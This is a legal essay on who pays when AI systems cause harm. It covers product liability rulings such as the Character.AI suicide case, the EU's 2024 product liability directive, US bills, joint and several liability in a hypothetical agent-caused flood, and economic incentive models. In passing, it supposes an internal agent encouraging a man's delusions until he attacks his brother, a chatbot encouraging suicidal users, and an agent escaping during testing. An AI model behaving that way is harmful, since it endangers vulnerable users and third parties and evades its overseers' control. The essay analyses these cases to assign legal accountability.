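All this assumes that the model is a product. The Restatement (Third) defines products mainly as tangible goods sold for use or consumption, and excludes services. Its reporters also noted that many commentators wanted software treated as a product, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

The main AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. He became deeply attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the product claims, arguing that the app was a service.

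Courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products. In one case that Conway discussed, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its expressive content. In another, a man hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea it conveyed.

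Conway made the same distinction. Sewell's mother complained about what the characters said, but she also complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects of this kind, and not from the ideas or expressions in it.

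The line is hard to apply to a language model because its main output is words. A tendency to encourage suicidal users, for example, is arguably a flaw both in how the app works and in what it says. An agent that opens a valve is an easier case because the householders' complaint is about what it did. The ruling also does not establish that AI models are products, since it concerned an app, and Conway was deciding only whether the suit could continue.

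She also let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that it made a component. The maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially participates in building it into a product and this makes the product defective. The complaint alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property, AI technology, and cloud computing that the app could not run without. An allegation that Character.AI merely used technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough. A developer that supplies a model to another firm could face the same claim.

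The settlement, one of a group in four states, came before an appeals court could review the ruling, scenarica notes. No later ruling appears to have settled the question for AI models. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against the company that February. In April a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue its suit against OpenAI. The dispute was over whether a parallel state case should end the federal one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

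OpenAI still denies that ChatGPT is a product, and argued this in October 2026 when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's app was a product. In 2023 a California state court held that social media platforms were not products, while a federal court in California held that some of their features could be.

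### When nothing is sold

Even if models are products, American product liability covers only products that someone sells or otherwise distributes commercially. A developer that runs an unreleased agent inside its own firm has not distributed it. Ramakrishnan imagines an internal sales agent that chats with strangers on message boards and encourages one man's delusions about his brother. The man then attacks his brother, who could sue the developer in negligence but not in product liability. The same is true if someone steals stored weights, or if a developer gives a private copy to an outside tester who misuses it.

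It is less clear whether product liability applies to open-weight releases. A company may give a model away to increase demand for something it sells, and the Restatement (Third) treats a free product as commercially distributed if the purpose is to promote other business. A developer with no such motive would almost certainly be outside the rule. Courts could extend the rule to free releases, but Ramakrishnan points out that a hobbyist who put the free model in a small public app might then also be liable for its defects, because product liability normally applies to everyone in the chain of distribution.

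Customers who use a hosted model often pay for it but never receive a copy. That alone may not defeat a claim, since courts have long applied product liability to companies that lease goods. Claims about what the developer does after release are harder. If its staff fail to notice that a customer is using the model to plan an attack, that is a failure of supervision, which is hard to call a product defect.

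### The European directive

The EU has settled much of this by legislation. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. *Neue Produkthaftung*, a German-language guide (Januschewsky, 2026), explains that the new directive expressly includes software, whether installed on a device or offered through the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that publishes model weights for business reasons could still be liable.

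Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design. Courts must consider, among other things, a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that still controls the product can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply one needed for safety. This rule fits hosted models well because their developers keep control of them after release.

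Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
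- Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely gets the benefit of a presumption on that point.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The householders could use the presumption about obvious malfunctions if the agent opened storm valves during routine maintenance. Even without it, they would have a better chance than under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, which kept the fault requirement.

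The most important defense for AI developers is the development risk defense, which frees a manufacturer from liability if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is objective, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance if others knew how to find the fault. It applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so the developer of a hosted model can't rely only on what people knew at release. Still, the defense could protect a careful developer whose model behaves in a way no one foresaw, which is when an injured person would most want strict liability. Member states may remove the defense for particular kinds of products under certain conditions.

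If a manufacturer builds another company's defective component into its product, both companies may be liable. In the flood case, the householders could sue the firm that made the pump agent and, if the underlying model was defective, the model's developer. The developer could defend itself by showing that the defect came from the other firm's design or instructions. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

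How the directive applies to internal use remains uncertain. Januschewsky doubts that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT becomes a manufacturer, and that seems right. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes people who make products for their own use, and the directive covers products put into service as well as those sold, so a developer running its own agent commercially in the EU might be liable. The directive may still not cover an agent that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes harm during testing as part of the renewed debate over liability.

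The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. It excludes property used only for business, so the householders could claim for their homes but the shopkeepers could not claim for their stock. They could not claim for lost sales either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly says that a company that sells a financial agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

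Member states have to write the directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, 2026, and the government published it on October 27. Austria's justice ministry had a draft, but no government bill had reached parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky. A directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the country's 1988 statute until parliament acts. EU lawmakers are also divided over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

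### Two American bills

In September 2025 US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which would make every AI system a product under federal law and let injured people sue a developer on four grounds. Two of them, careless design and inadequate warnings, require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. For design, the plaintiff must also identify a reasonable alternative unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The third, breach of an express promise about the product, doesn't depend on carelessness.

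The fourth is strict, so a developer would have to pay if its system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when sold or distributed, even if the developer had taken all possible care. The bill doesn't define that condition. Strict liability would add little for most trained models if judges borrowed the alternative-design test, but it could add a great deal if they asked what an ordinary user expects.

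The bill's definition of "design" answers part of Ramakrishnan's objection, since it includes the choice of training data, testing, and even unexpected skills or behaviors. The bill also covers financial, reputational and emotional harm, so a shopkeeper who lost only sales could sue. Internal use would remain a problem because both the strict claim and the alternative-design test refer to the time of sale or distribution, even though the definition of a developer includes firms that build systems for themselves.

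The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. It went to committee when they introduced it and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

New Jersey's A5607 is stricter but covers only chatbots. It would impose a duty to ensure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user", and the provider could be liable despite taking all reasonable care, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. The duty would apply to businesses that distribute chatbots as well as to developers. Read literally, it would not require a user to show a defect, though a court might infer that requirement from the bill's treatment of chatbots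 as products. Because the duty protects users, it would not obviously help other people, such as householders whose street an agent floods.

Another New Jersey bill, A5090, treats fault differently. It would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, but platforms that had made reasonable efforts would have a defense. An Assembly committee approved A5607 on October 19, 2026, by five votes to one with one abstention. In mid-November, A5607 was before the Appropriations Committee, and the full Assembly had not voted on it.

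### What a plaintiff must prove

The three American rules differ in what the householders must prove against the developer:

| | Negligence | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The developer owed a duty of care | The model is a product that someone sold or distributed commercially | The developer itself carried on the activity |
| What made the developer liable | It failed to take reasonable care | The product had a defect in manufacture, design or warnings | The activity was uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care |
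| Causation | The carelessness caused the harm | The defect caused the harm | The danger that justified strict liability caused the harm |
| Usual limit on harm | Physical harm, with narrow exceptions | Physical harm to people or other property | Physical harm |
| If the developer was careful | It wins | It loses if the product was defective | It loses if the activity qualifies |

In the flood case, the strongest product claim may be against the firm that adapted the model for pumps. It sold a finished system for a known purpose, and a confirmation step is an alternative design that a jury can easily understand. To recover from the original developer, the householders would have to show either that the model itself was defective or that the developer had substantially helped build it into the pump system. Under the dangerous-activity rule, they would not have to show a defect, but they would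 first have to persuade a judge that supplying the model was abnormally dangerous.

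## Joint and several liability along an AI supply chain

Suppose the householders persuade a court that the developer and other firms in the chain are liable. The court must then decide how much the householders can collect from each firm, and who bears the loss if some of the firms have no money.

### How the rule works

Joint and several liability usually applies when several parties are liable for an indivisible harm, meaning one that nobody can split into parts caused by different parties. For example, if a developer's agent and a water company's careless digging together flood a house, nobody can say which rooms each one flooded. If the agent had flooded one street and the digging had flooded another, the harms would be separate, and each party would pay only for the harm it caused.

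*Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a guide by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, last updated in June 2026, lists two other situations in which parties share liability. They may act together to commit a tort, or one may be vicariously liable for another, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs at work.

Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole loss from any liable party, which may then seek contribution from the others. But the rule does not make anyone liable who was not already, so victims must first prove a ground of liability against each defendant. A cloud company that ran the AI agent, for example, owes nothing, however rich it is, unless it was careless, supplied a defective product or did something that carries strict liability.

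According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, most states refuse contribution to a party that settles with the victims unless the settlement also ends the other party's liability to them. A developer that settles for the whole loss should therefore have the householders release the water company too. The time limit for claiming contribution generally runs from the payment rather than the accident. Alabama allows almost no contribution, so a developer that pays for a flood there may have to bear the whole loss even if the other firms are solvent.

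### A $100 million flood

Now suppose the flood covers a whole district and causes $100 million in damage, and the user who instructed the agent is an outside maintenance contractor instead of the water company's own engineer. A court assigns 50 percent of the responsibility to the developer of the base model, 20 percent to the firm that fine-tuned it for pumps, 20 percent to the water company that deployed it and 10 percent to the contractor. The fine-tuner and the contractor are insolvent and pay nothing.

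Under several liability, the victims collect $50 million from the developer and $20 million from the water company. They lose the other $30 million. If the user had been the water company's employee, the company would have owed the user's $10 million as well.

Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect all $100 million from the developer. The developer then recovers $20 million from the water company in contribution and bears $80 million, which is its own share plus the $30 million the insolvent parties owed.

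The victims could instead collect everything from the water company. If the court didn't reallocate the insolvent parties' shares, the company would recover $50 million from the developer and bear $50 million, two and a half times its own share. To keep the victims' choice of defendant from determining how much each solvent firm finally pays, some states divide the insolvent parties' shares among the solvent parties in proportion to their responsibility. The developer has five-sevenths of the solvent parties' combined responsibility, so it takes on $21.4 million of the missing $30 million and bears $71.4 million in all. The water company bears $28.6 million.

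Another approach makes a party jointly liable only if its share of responsibility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 50 percent, the developer owes the victims the whole $100 million and the water company owes only its own $20 million. If the court had instead assigned 49 percent to the developer and 11 percent to the contractor, neither solvent firm would reach the threshold, and the victims would collect only $69 million. A difference of one percentage point would cost them $31 million, and no jury can measure responsibility that precisely.

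A 2003 Texas law makes a defendant jointly liable if its share of responsibility is "greater than 50 percent", so a developer at exactly half would owe only its own share. *Joint and Several Liability Reform*, published by the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for limits on liability, summarizes the threshold as "50% or more responsible", which would make that developer jointly liable.

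### Five schemes and fifty states

The American Law Institute's *Torts* (2000), the volume of the Restatement (Third) on apportioning liability, sets out five schemes for indivisible harm, labelled Tracks A to E. The first four are full joint and several liability (Track A), several liability (Track B), joint and several liability with reallocation (Track C), and a scheme based on a threshold (Track D). Under Track C, a victim who was partly responsible for the harm also bears a proportionate part of any share that cannot be collected.

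Under Track E, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as repair bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. Most of the damages for a flooded house are economic, so the victims would usually collect nearly everything. If the flood had injured people and $40 million of the $100 million were for pain and suffering, the victims would collect all $60 million of their economic losses and 70 percent of the other $40 million, for a total of $88 million.

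| Scheme | Victims receive | Developer bears | Water company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Joint and several, collected from the developer | $100m | $80m | $20m |
| A. Joint and several, collected from the water company | $100m | $50m | $50m |
| B. Several | $70m | $50m | $20m |
| C. Joint and several with reallocation | $100m | $71.4m | $28.6m |
| D. Threshold of at least half | $100m | $80m | $20m |
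| E. By type of damages, with $40m for pain and suffering | $88m | $68m | $20m |

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer count seven states that keep full joint and several liability: Alabama, Delaware, Maryland, Massachusetts, North Carolina, Rhode Island and Virginia. Another 29 limit it in some way, and 14 have replaced it with several liability. Other counts differ because many states have exceptions that are hard to classify. *The Consequences of Being Even 1% Liable*, by the international law firm Kennedys, lists 15 jurisdictions that keep the full rule, while ATRA (2025) says that 40 states have modified it.

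How much the victims of an AI accident can collect depends heavily on where it happens. Florida is a several-only state, so the victims of a flood there would probably collect $70 million. California uses a version of Track E, so victims there could collect their whole property loss from the developer. Some several-only states make exceptions for particular dangers. Arizona excepts cases involving hazardous waste, according to Leesfield's *Survey by State of Apportionment of Fault in Inadequate Security Cases*, which is old and cites the 1994 statute. A legislature could make a similar exception for advanced AI without restoring full joint and several liability for every car accident.

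Defendants can also reduce their shares by blaming someone who is not in court. As ATRA notes, Texas lets a defendant designate a responsible third party without joining that party to the suit. A developer might name a hacker who has not been caught, or an anonymous person who retrained the model. Under several liability, every percentage point of fault the jury assigns to that person reduces the victims' compensation.

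### Is it fair to a small contributor?

The usual objection to joint and several liability is that a party with little responsibility may have to pay for everyone. In the example, if the developer also became insolvent, the water company would owe $100 million despite bearing only 20 percent of the responsibility, and would have nobody to recover it from. A firm with 1 percent of the responsibility could be in the same position. ATRA wants each defendant to pay only in proportion to its responsibility. As a compromise, it would accept a threshold, such as 25 percent, below which a defendant owes only its own share.

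The traditional reply, as summarized by Kennedys, is that leaving an innocent victim without compensation would be even less fair. Once the fine-tuner and the contractor have failed, someone else has to bear their $30 million share, and several liability leaves it with the householders, who were not responsible for any of the harm.

The percentages compare the defendants with one another, so a 20 percent share does not mean that the water company caused a fifth of the flood. If the company had not connected the agent to live valves, there would have been no flood. This is a good answer to the complaint that the company is paying for damage it did not cause, but it can't justify the rule by itself. The factory that made the valves was also a necessary cause of the flood, and nobody thinks it should pay.

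The water company, unlike the factory, did something wrong. Courts that defend joint and several liability usually rely on such fault, comparing an innocent victim with a wrongdoer. The argument is weaker when the defendant is strictly liable and took every reasonable precaution. A defender of the combined proposal therefore needs another reason to make a careful developer pay an insolvent fine-tuner's share. The best one is probably that the developer chose to do business with the fine-tuner and could have asked about its insurance first, whereas the householders had no such choice. This reason is good for hosted access but poor for an open-weight release, where the developer may never learn who fine-tunes its model.

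### Dividing responsibility between careful and careless parties

Suppose the developer was careful but strictly liable, the other three parties were careless, and all four are liable for the flood. A jury can't divide liability just by comparing how careless they were, because the developer wasn't careless. The American Law Institute's apportionment volume therefore uses "responsibility" instead of fault. Under its approach, the jury considers the nature of each party's risky conduct, including how aware the party was of the risk, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. A strictly liable party can therefore have a share even if it did nothing wrong. State statutes often refer to percentages of "fault", and some define the word to include strict liability.

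A jury using these factors might well assign a careful developer less than half. If it assigned 30 percent to the developer and 40 percent to the water company, with the other two shares unchanged, the developer would bear $60 million under the full rule after the water company contributed its share. Under a threshold of half, neither solvent firm would be jointly liable, and the victims would collect $70 million. Threshold rules therefore fit badly with strict liability, because the careful developers that only strict liability can hold liable are likely to fall below the threshold.

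Lawmakers could instead divide the cost by causation. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of its model bill, says that frontier developers would share the cost according to each one's "proximate causal contribution". This avoids comparing a careful party with a careless one, but it's hard to say what a causal contribution of 50 percent would mean, because the model, the fine-tuning, the valves and the instruction were each necessary for the flood. A court would probably consider how much control each party had and how much risk it added, much as courts do now.

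### When nobody knows which party caused the harm

So far, the victims have known whose model opened the valves. Suppose instead that the water company ran two agents from different developers, and the logs do not show which agent sent the command to open them. The householders can't prove that either developer probably caused the flood, because the chance is 50 percent for each.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). In November 1945 Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men. A bird flew up between him and them, and both men fired toward him from 75 yards away. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. The pellet that hit his eye did most of the damage, and nobody could tell which gun it came from. The court found both men negligent and shifted the burden of proof to them, so each was liable for the whole injury unless he could show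 he had not caused it. Otherwise, both would have escaped liability by blaming each other.

*Summers* would help the householders if both developers had been careless, but if only one had been, the householders would have to prove that its agent sent the command. Strict liability could extend the rule, since a court that held both developers strictly liable for running such agents might shift the burden of proof to them without finding either careless. But the court in *Summers* stressed that both hunters were wrongdoers, and a judge might refuse to apply its reasoning to a careful developer whose agent may have done nothing.

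The householders do not need to rely on *Summers* if both agents contributed to the flood. If one agent misread the water level and the other opened the valves because of that reading, the flood is an ordinary indivisible harm with two causes. Many accidents involving several agents will probably be like this.

*Summers* is harder to apply when there are many possible sources of the harm. The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that could cause cancer in their daughters years later. Judith Sindell developed a tumor but could not find out who had made the pills her mother took. About 200 companies had made the drug, and only five were before the court. Justice Mosk, writing for a four-to-three majority, held that *Summers* did not fit because the company responsible might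 not be among the five.

The majority created a new rule instead. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay its market share of her damages unless it proved it could not have made the pills her mother took. She claimed that Eli Lilly and five or six other firms had made 90 percent of the drug. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it had very probably played no part in the injury. The majority answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

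The same court confirmed in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that this liability is several. If the companies Sindell sued had made 90 percent of the DES, she would collect 90 percent of her damages. *Sindell* makes causation easier to prove without making any company pay another's share.

The market-share rule from *Sindell* is poorly suited to attacks that might have come from any of several AI models. All the companies made DES to the same formula, so a company's share of sales was a fair estimate of the chance that its pills had caused the injury. AI models differ much more. A developer with 60 percent of the market and strong safeguards may be a less likely source of a cyberattack than one with 10 percent and no safeguards, but under the market-share rule the first developer would pay six times as much. A court could instead try to estimate each developer's share of the risk, but that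 would be far harder than counting sales.

Copies of an open-weight model are interchangeable, like the DES pills in *Sindell*, until someone retrains them. But if a thousand people run the same model and one copy attacks a water system, the victims know whose model it was but not who was running it. Since 999 of the users may have done nothing wrong, neither *Summers* nor *Sindell* gives the victims a good claim against them, and the victims would have to seek compensation from the developer.

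Even identifying the model may be hard. Ramakrishnan notes that hosted access can leave a log of what a customer did, but an attacker who downloads a model can run it without leaving any record with the developer. His best example of courts relaxing the proof of causation is asbestos, where the usual standard would have made it very hard for cancer victims to recover from any manufacturer. But Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability* reports that courts across the country have widely rejected market-share liability. Reed Smith is a law firm that defends companies in such suits, so it has reason to welcome that trend.

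The theory of liability in *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972) failed in *Sindell* but might suit frontier AI better. In *Hall*, blasting caps had injured thirteen children in twelve explosions, and the children could not say who had made each cap. They sued six companies that made up nearly the whole American industry, along with the industry's trade association. A federal trial court was willing to shift the burden of proof to all the defendants because they had followed a common safety standard, had left part of their safety work to the association and so had jointly controlled the risk. The court warned that what was fair for five or ten producers might be unreasonable for a large, scattered industry.

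Only a handful of firms train frontier models, and in 2023 four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum to work together on safety. To hold developers jointly liable on that basis, a plaintiff would have to show that they had set a common standard that caused the harm. The court in *Sindell* held that companies do not act in concert merely by relying on one another's tests, and developers that copy each other's safety evaluations would have the same defense.

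### What contracts can change

Firms in the chain can shift the loss among themselves by contract, but those contracts do not bind the householders, who never signed them. The main device is an indemnity, a promise to cover the whole of what another party has to pay. The law sometimes requires indemnity even without a contract. In product liability, Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer note that a manufacturer must indemnify an innocent retailer that sold its defective product. AI developers' contracts tend to shift the loss the other way, down the chain to their customers.

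Under the version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* current in late November 2026, for example, Anthropic promises to indemnify business customers against claims that their authorized use of its models infringed someone's intellectual property. It makes no such promise about bodily injury or property damage. The customer must indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims related to the customer's inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. The customer is also responsible for judging whether the model's output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it.

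The clause about inputs could be very broad, because an agent usually acts on an instruction, and an instruction is an input. Suppose the developer in the flood example used these terms and the water company bought access directly from it. The developer could argue that the householders' claim is related to the instruction given to the agent, so the company must cover the entire judgment. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, as covering only claims about the data a customer supplies. The indemnity also does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from the developer's own violation of law.

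The terms also cap what each party owes the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. The cap covers claims in negligence and strict liability, but not the indemnities. Suppose the water company had paid $2 million in fees and the victims collected the whole $100 million from it. The company would normally claim $50 million from the developer in contribution. If a court held that the cap applied to that claim, the company would recover $2 million and bear $98 million. Because the cap applies to both parties, it could also reduce the developer's $20 million claim against the company to $2 million. The cap covers only claims "related to these Terms", and the two sides would dispute whether that includes a claim for contribution.

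An indemnity is worth only as much as the party that gave it can pay. In the original example, the developer's customer is the fine-tuner, which sold the finished agent to the water company. The fine-tuner may owe the developer an indemnity for the full $100 million, but it is insolvent, so the developer still bears $80 million.

Caps like this are common. A March 2025 benchmark by the contract-rating firm TermScout and Stanford's CodeX center found that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while 33 percent offered customers an indemnity for intellectual property claims, according to State of AI, an online reference on the industry. Terms for individual users can shift losses too. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in such terms, OpenAI's updated terms of September 2026 include an instruction to monitor agents and make users liable for the transactions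 their agents carry out.

The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or repair the underlying model. Its model bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. The complaint is fair when a hidden tendency of the model caused the harm, but less convincing when a customer gave an agent far more access than it needed, because the customer was in the best position to prevent the accident. A ban on every indemnity would treat both cases alike. Nuclear law goes further and places all the liability on the plant's operator.

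### Hazardous-waste cleanup as a working model

The United States has combined strict liability with joint and several liability since 1980, when Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA, or Superfund). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guide *Superfund Liability* lists four groups that may have to pay for cleaning up a contaminated site: its current owners and operators, those who owned or operated it when the waste was dumped, those who arranged for the disposal, and the transporters who chose the site. Following industry standards is no defense. EPA explains elsewhere that the government need only show that the site held waste of the same type as the defendant's, without tracing the leak to that defendant's waste.

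CERCLA, the US law on hazardous waste cleanup, deals with problems that also arise in an AI supply chain. Many firms contribute to a single harm, records are poor, and some firms have gone out of business by the time anyone sues. Congress also set up a trust fund to pay for cleanups when the responsible parties can't. But CERCLA mainly covers cleanup costs and damage to natural resources, so a neighbor who falls ill from the waste has to sue under other law.

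Joint and several liability under CERCLA requires indivisible harm, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009) shows how a defendant can avoid it. Brown & Bryant stored and sold farm chemicals in Arvin, California, on a site it mostly owned, with a smaller parcel leased from two railroads. Chemicals spilled for years and reached the groundwater. The company was insolvent by 1989, and by 1998 the federal and state governments had spent more than $8 million on the site. The governments sued the railroads and Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals.

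The trial judge held that the harm was divisible and worked out the railroads' share from three figures. Their parcel made up 19 percent of the site, Brown & Bryant had leased it for 45 percent of the time it operated there, and the chemicals that mattered on that parcel accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination:

0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 0.06

He then allowed for errors of up to 50 percent, which raised the railroads' share from 6 to 9 percent. The appeals court thought these estimates too rough and held the railroads liable for everything. The Supreme Court restored the 9 percent, which reduced the railroads' share of the $8 million the governments had spent by 1998 to about $720,000. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009), a law firm's note to clients, called the decision a "stark shift" away from joint and several liability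 and observed that it left the government to pay a large share that nobody else would. *Tomorrow's News Today* (2014) says the ruling somewhat revived defendants' arguments for dividing the harm.

The defendant still has to prove a reasonable basis for dividing the harm, and the court may not divide it merely because that seems fair. Courts consider fairness later, when the liable parties seek contribution from one another. A developer could rarely prove such a basis after a single flood, because no measure like acreage or years of use would show how much of the water was due to its model. It would have a better chance if agents built on several models had broken into hundreds of computers and the logs showed which model was behind each break-in. Good logs would then help careful developers limit what they owe, but victims would recover less when another developer could not pay.

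The ruling on Shell may matter even more for AI. CERCLA covers anyone who "arranged for" the disposal of hazardous waste, and Shell knew that some of its pesticide spilled during deliveries to Brown & Bryant. The Court held that this knowledge alone did not make Shell liable, because Shell was selling a useful product and did not intend to dispose of any of it. Shell had also given its distributors safety manuals and discounts for improving their equipment. Shell therefore paid nothing, although the trial judge had put its share at 6 percent.

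A developer that sells a useful model, knowing that some customers will cause harm with it, could make the same argument under a statute with similar wording. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, would have held Shell liable because it controlled how the pesticide was delivered. Shell had required distributors to store the pesticide in bulk because that was cheaper for Shell, and had specified the equipment for transferring it, even though every delivery caused spills. Her reasoning would apply more easily to a developer that hosts its model and decides how customers can use it than to one that publishes the weights and has no further involvement.

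## What the rules do to a developer's incentives

A developer that expects to pay for harm may test a model for longer, sell it to fewer customers or decide not to release it. Economists judge liability rules largely by these effects. The standard analysis, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), distinguishes how carefully a firm does something risky from how much of it the firm does.

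### Shavell's model

In the simplest version, only the firm can affect the risk, and its victims are strangers. The firm chooses a level of care, x, and a level of activity, y. Each unit of activity causes expected harm of l(x), which falls as care increases. The activity is worth a(x, y) to the firm after it has paid for care. Its value to society, W, is the firm's gain minus the harm:

W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

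A strictly liable firm pays for all the harm it causes, so its profit is also a(x, y) − y × l(x), and the choices that are best for the firm are best for society. Under negligence, a firm that takes the required care pays for none of the harm, so its profit is a(x, y) and it expands until more activity would bring no more profit.

Suppose a release would bring a developer $90 million before the cost of testing, and the developer can choose among three levels of testing:

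| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Testing plus harm | Developer's cost under negligence | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200m | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| Standard | $40m | $80m | $120m | $40m | $120m |
| Extended | $70m | $60m | $130m | $70m | $130m |

Standard testing is reasonable care, because extended testing costs $30 million more and prevents only $20 million of harm. If courts judge care accurately, standard testing is the developer's cheapest choice under both rules.

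The two rules lead the developer to different decisions about releasing the model. After standard testing, release earns the developer $50 million and creates $80 million in expected harm. Under negligence, the developer releases the model and keeps the $50 million. Under strict liability, it would lose $30 million, so it holds the model back. If nobody else benefits from the release, society would also lose $30 million, so holding the model back is right.

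A court could partly correct the negligence rule by requiring more care than is worthwhile in itself, which would make the activity less profitable. Shavell shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best negligence standard is therefore stricter than the best level of care. The correction is crude, however. In this example, requiring extended testing would reduce the developer's profit to $20 million but would not stop the release.

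Most activity is a matter of degree. In the earlier example of the pump agent, having an engineer confirm each valve change left a 0.2 percent chance of a $10 million flood, or $20,000 of expected harm per installation. Under negligence, the firm sells to every water company it can profit from. Under strict liability, it adds $20,000 to the price, and the companies that value the agent least stop buying it. Shavell describes the same effect with taxis, where people take too many rides if fares don't reflect injuries to pedestrians.

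The case for strict liability is weaker when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because they treat it as part of the price. Shavell finds that negligence and strict liability both work in that case. If customers underestimate the risk, they buy too much under negligence. Under strict liability, the price includes the expected harm, so their mistake doesn't affect how much they buy. The flooded householders are strangers who bought nothing from the developer, so the case for strict liability isn't weakened for them. A water company whose own pumps are damaged is a customer and can ask for a warranty. Chatbot users are customers too, but many may have little idea of the risk.

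Victims can sometimes affect the risk as well. Shavell proves that no liability rule can then give both sides the right incentive to limit their activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. This hardly matters for householders, who can do little about an agent at the waterworks, but it matters more for the water company, which decides how many valves to connect to the agent. Compensating the company for all its own losses would give it less reason to limit the agent's role.

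### Care that courts cannot see

Shavell's 1980 model assumes that courts judge care accurately. If they don't, strict liability has another advantage. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm that owns an old crane. Under negligence, the firm may keep the crane because it knows a victim would struggle to prove that the firm needed a newer one. A strictly liable firm will replace it if that costs less than the accidents it would prevent. AI developers make many similar choices, such as how many people watch for warnings at night and how long an engineer spends on a strange test result.

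The table above shows how much proof can matter. Suppose victims can prove 80 percent of the time that the model caused their harm, but can then prove only 20 percent of the time that the developer skipped its tests. Under negligence, skipping all testing would cost the developer an average of

0.8 × 0.2 × $200 million = $32 million

That is less than the $40 million cost of standard testing, so the developer skips the tests. Under strict liability, the developer's total cost would be $160 million without the tests and $104 million with them. The $104 million is the $40 million for the tests plus 80 percent of the $80 million of harm that would remain. The developer would therefore test the model if it released it.

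Courts can also err in the other direction. Suppose juries always accept extended testing but wrongly reject standard testing in two cases out of five. Standard testing then costs the developer $72 million on average, so the developer will pay $70 million for extended testing even though the extra tests aren't worth their cost. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* (*South Carolina Law Review*) argues that even small errors, equally likely in either direction, substantially distort how much care firms take under negligence. Strict liability avoids these errors because the court doesn't judge care, although courts can still make mistakes about causation and damages.

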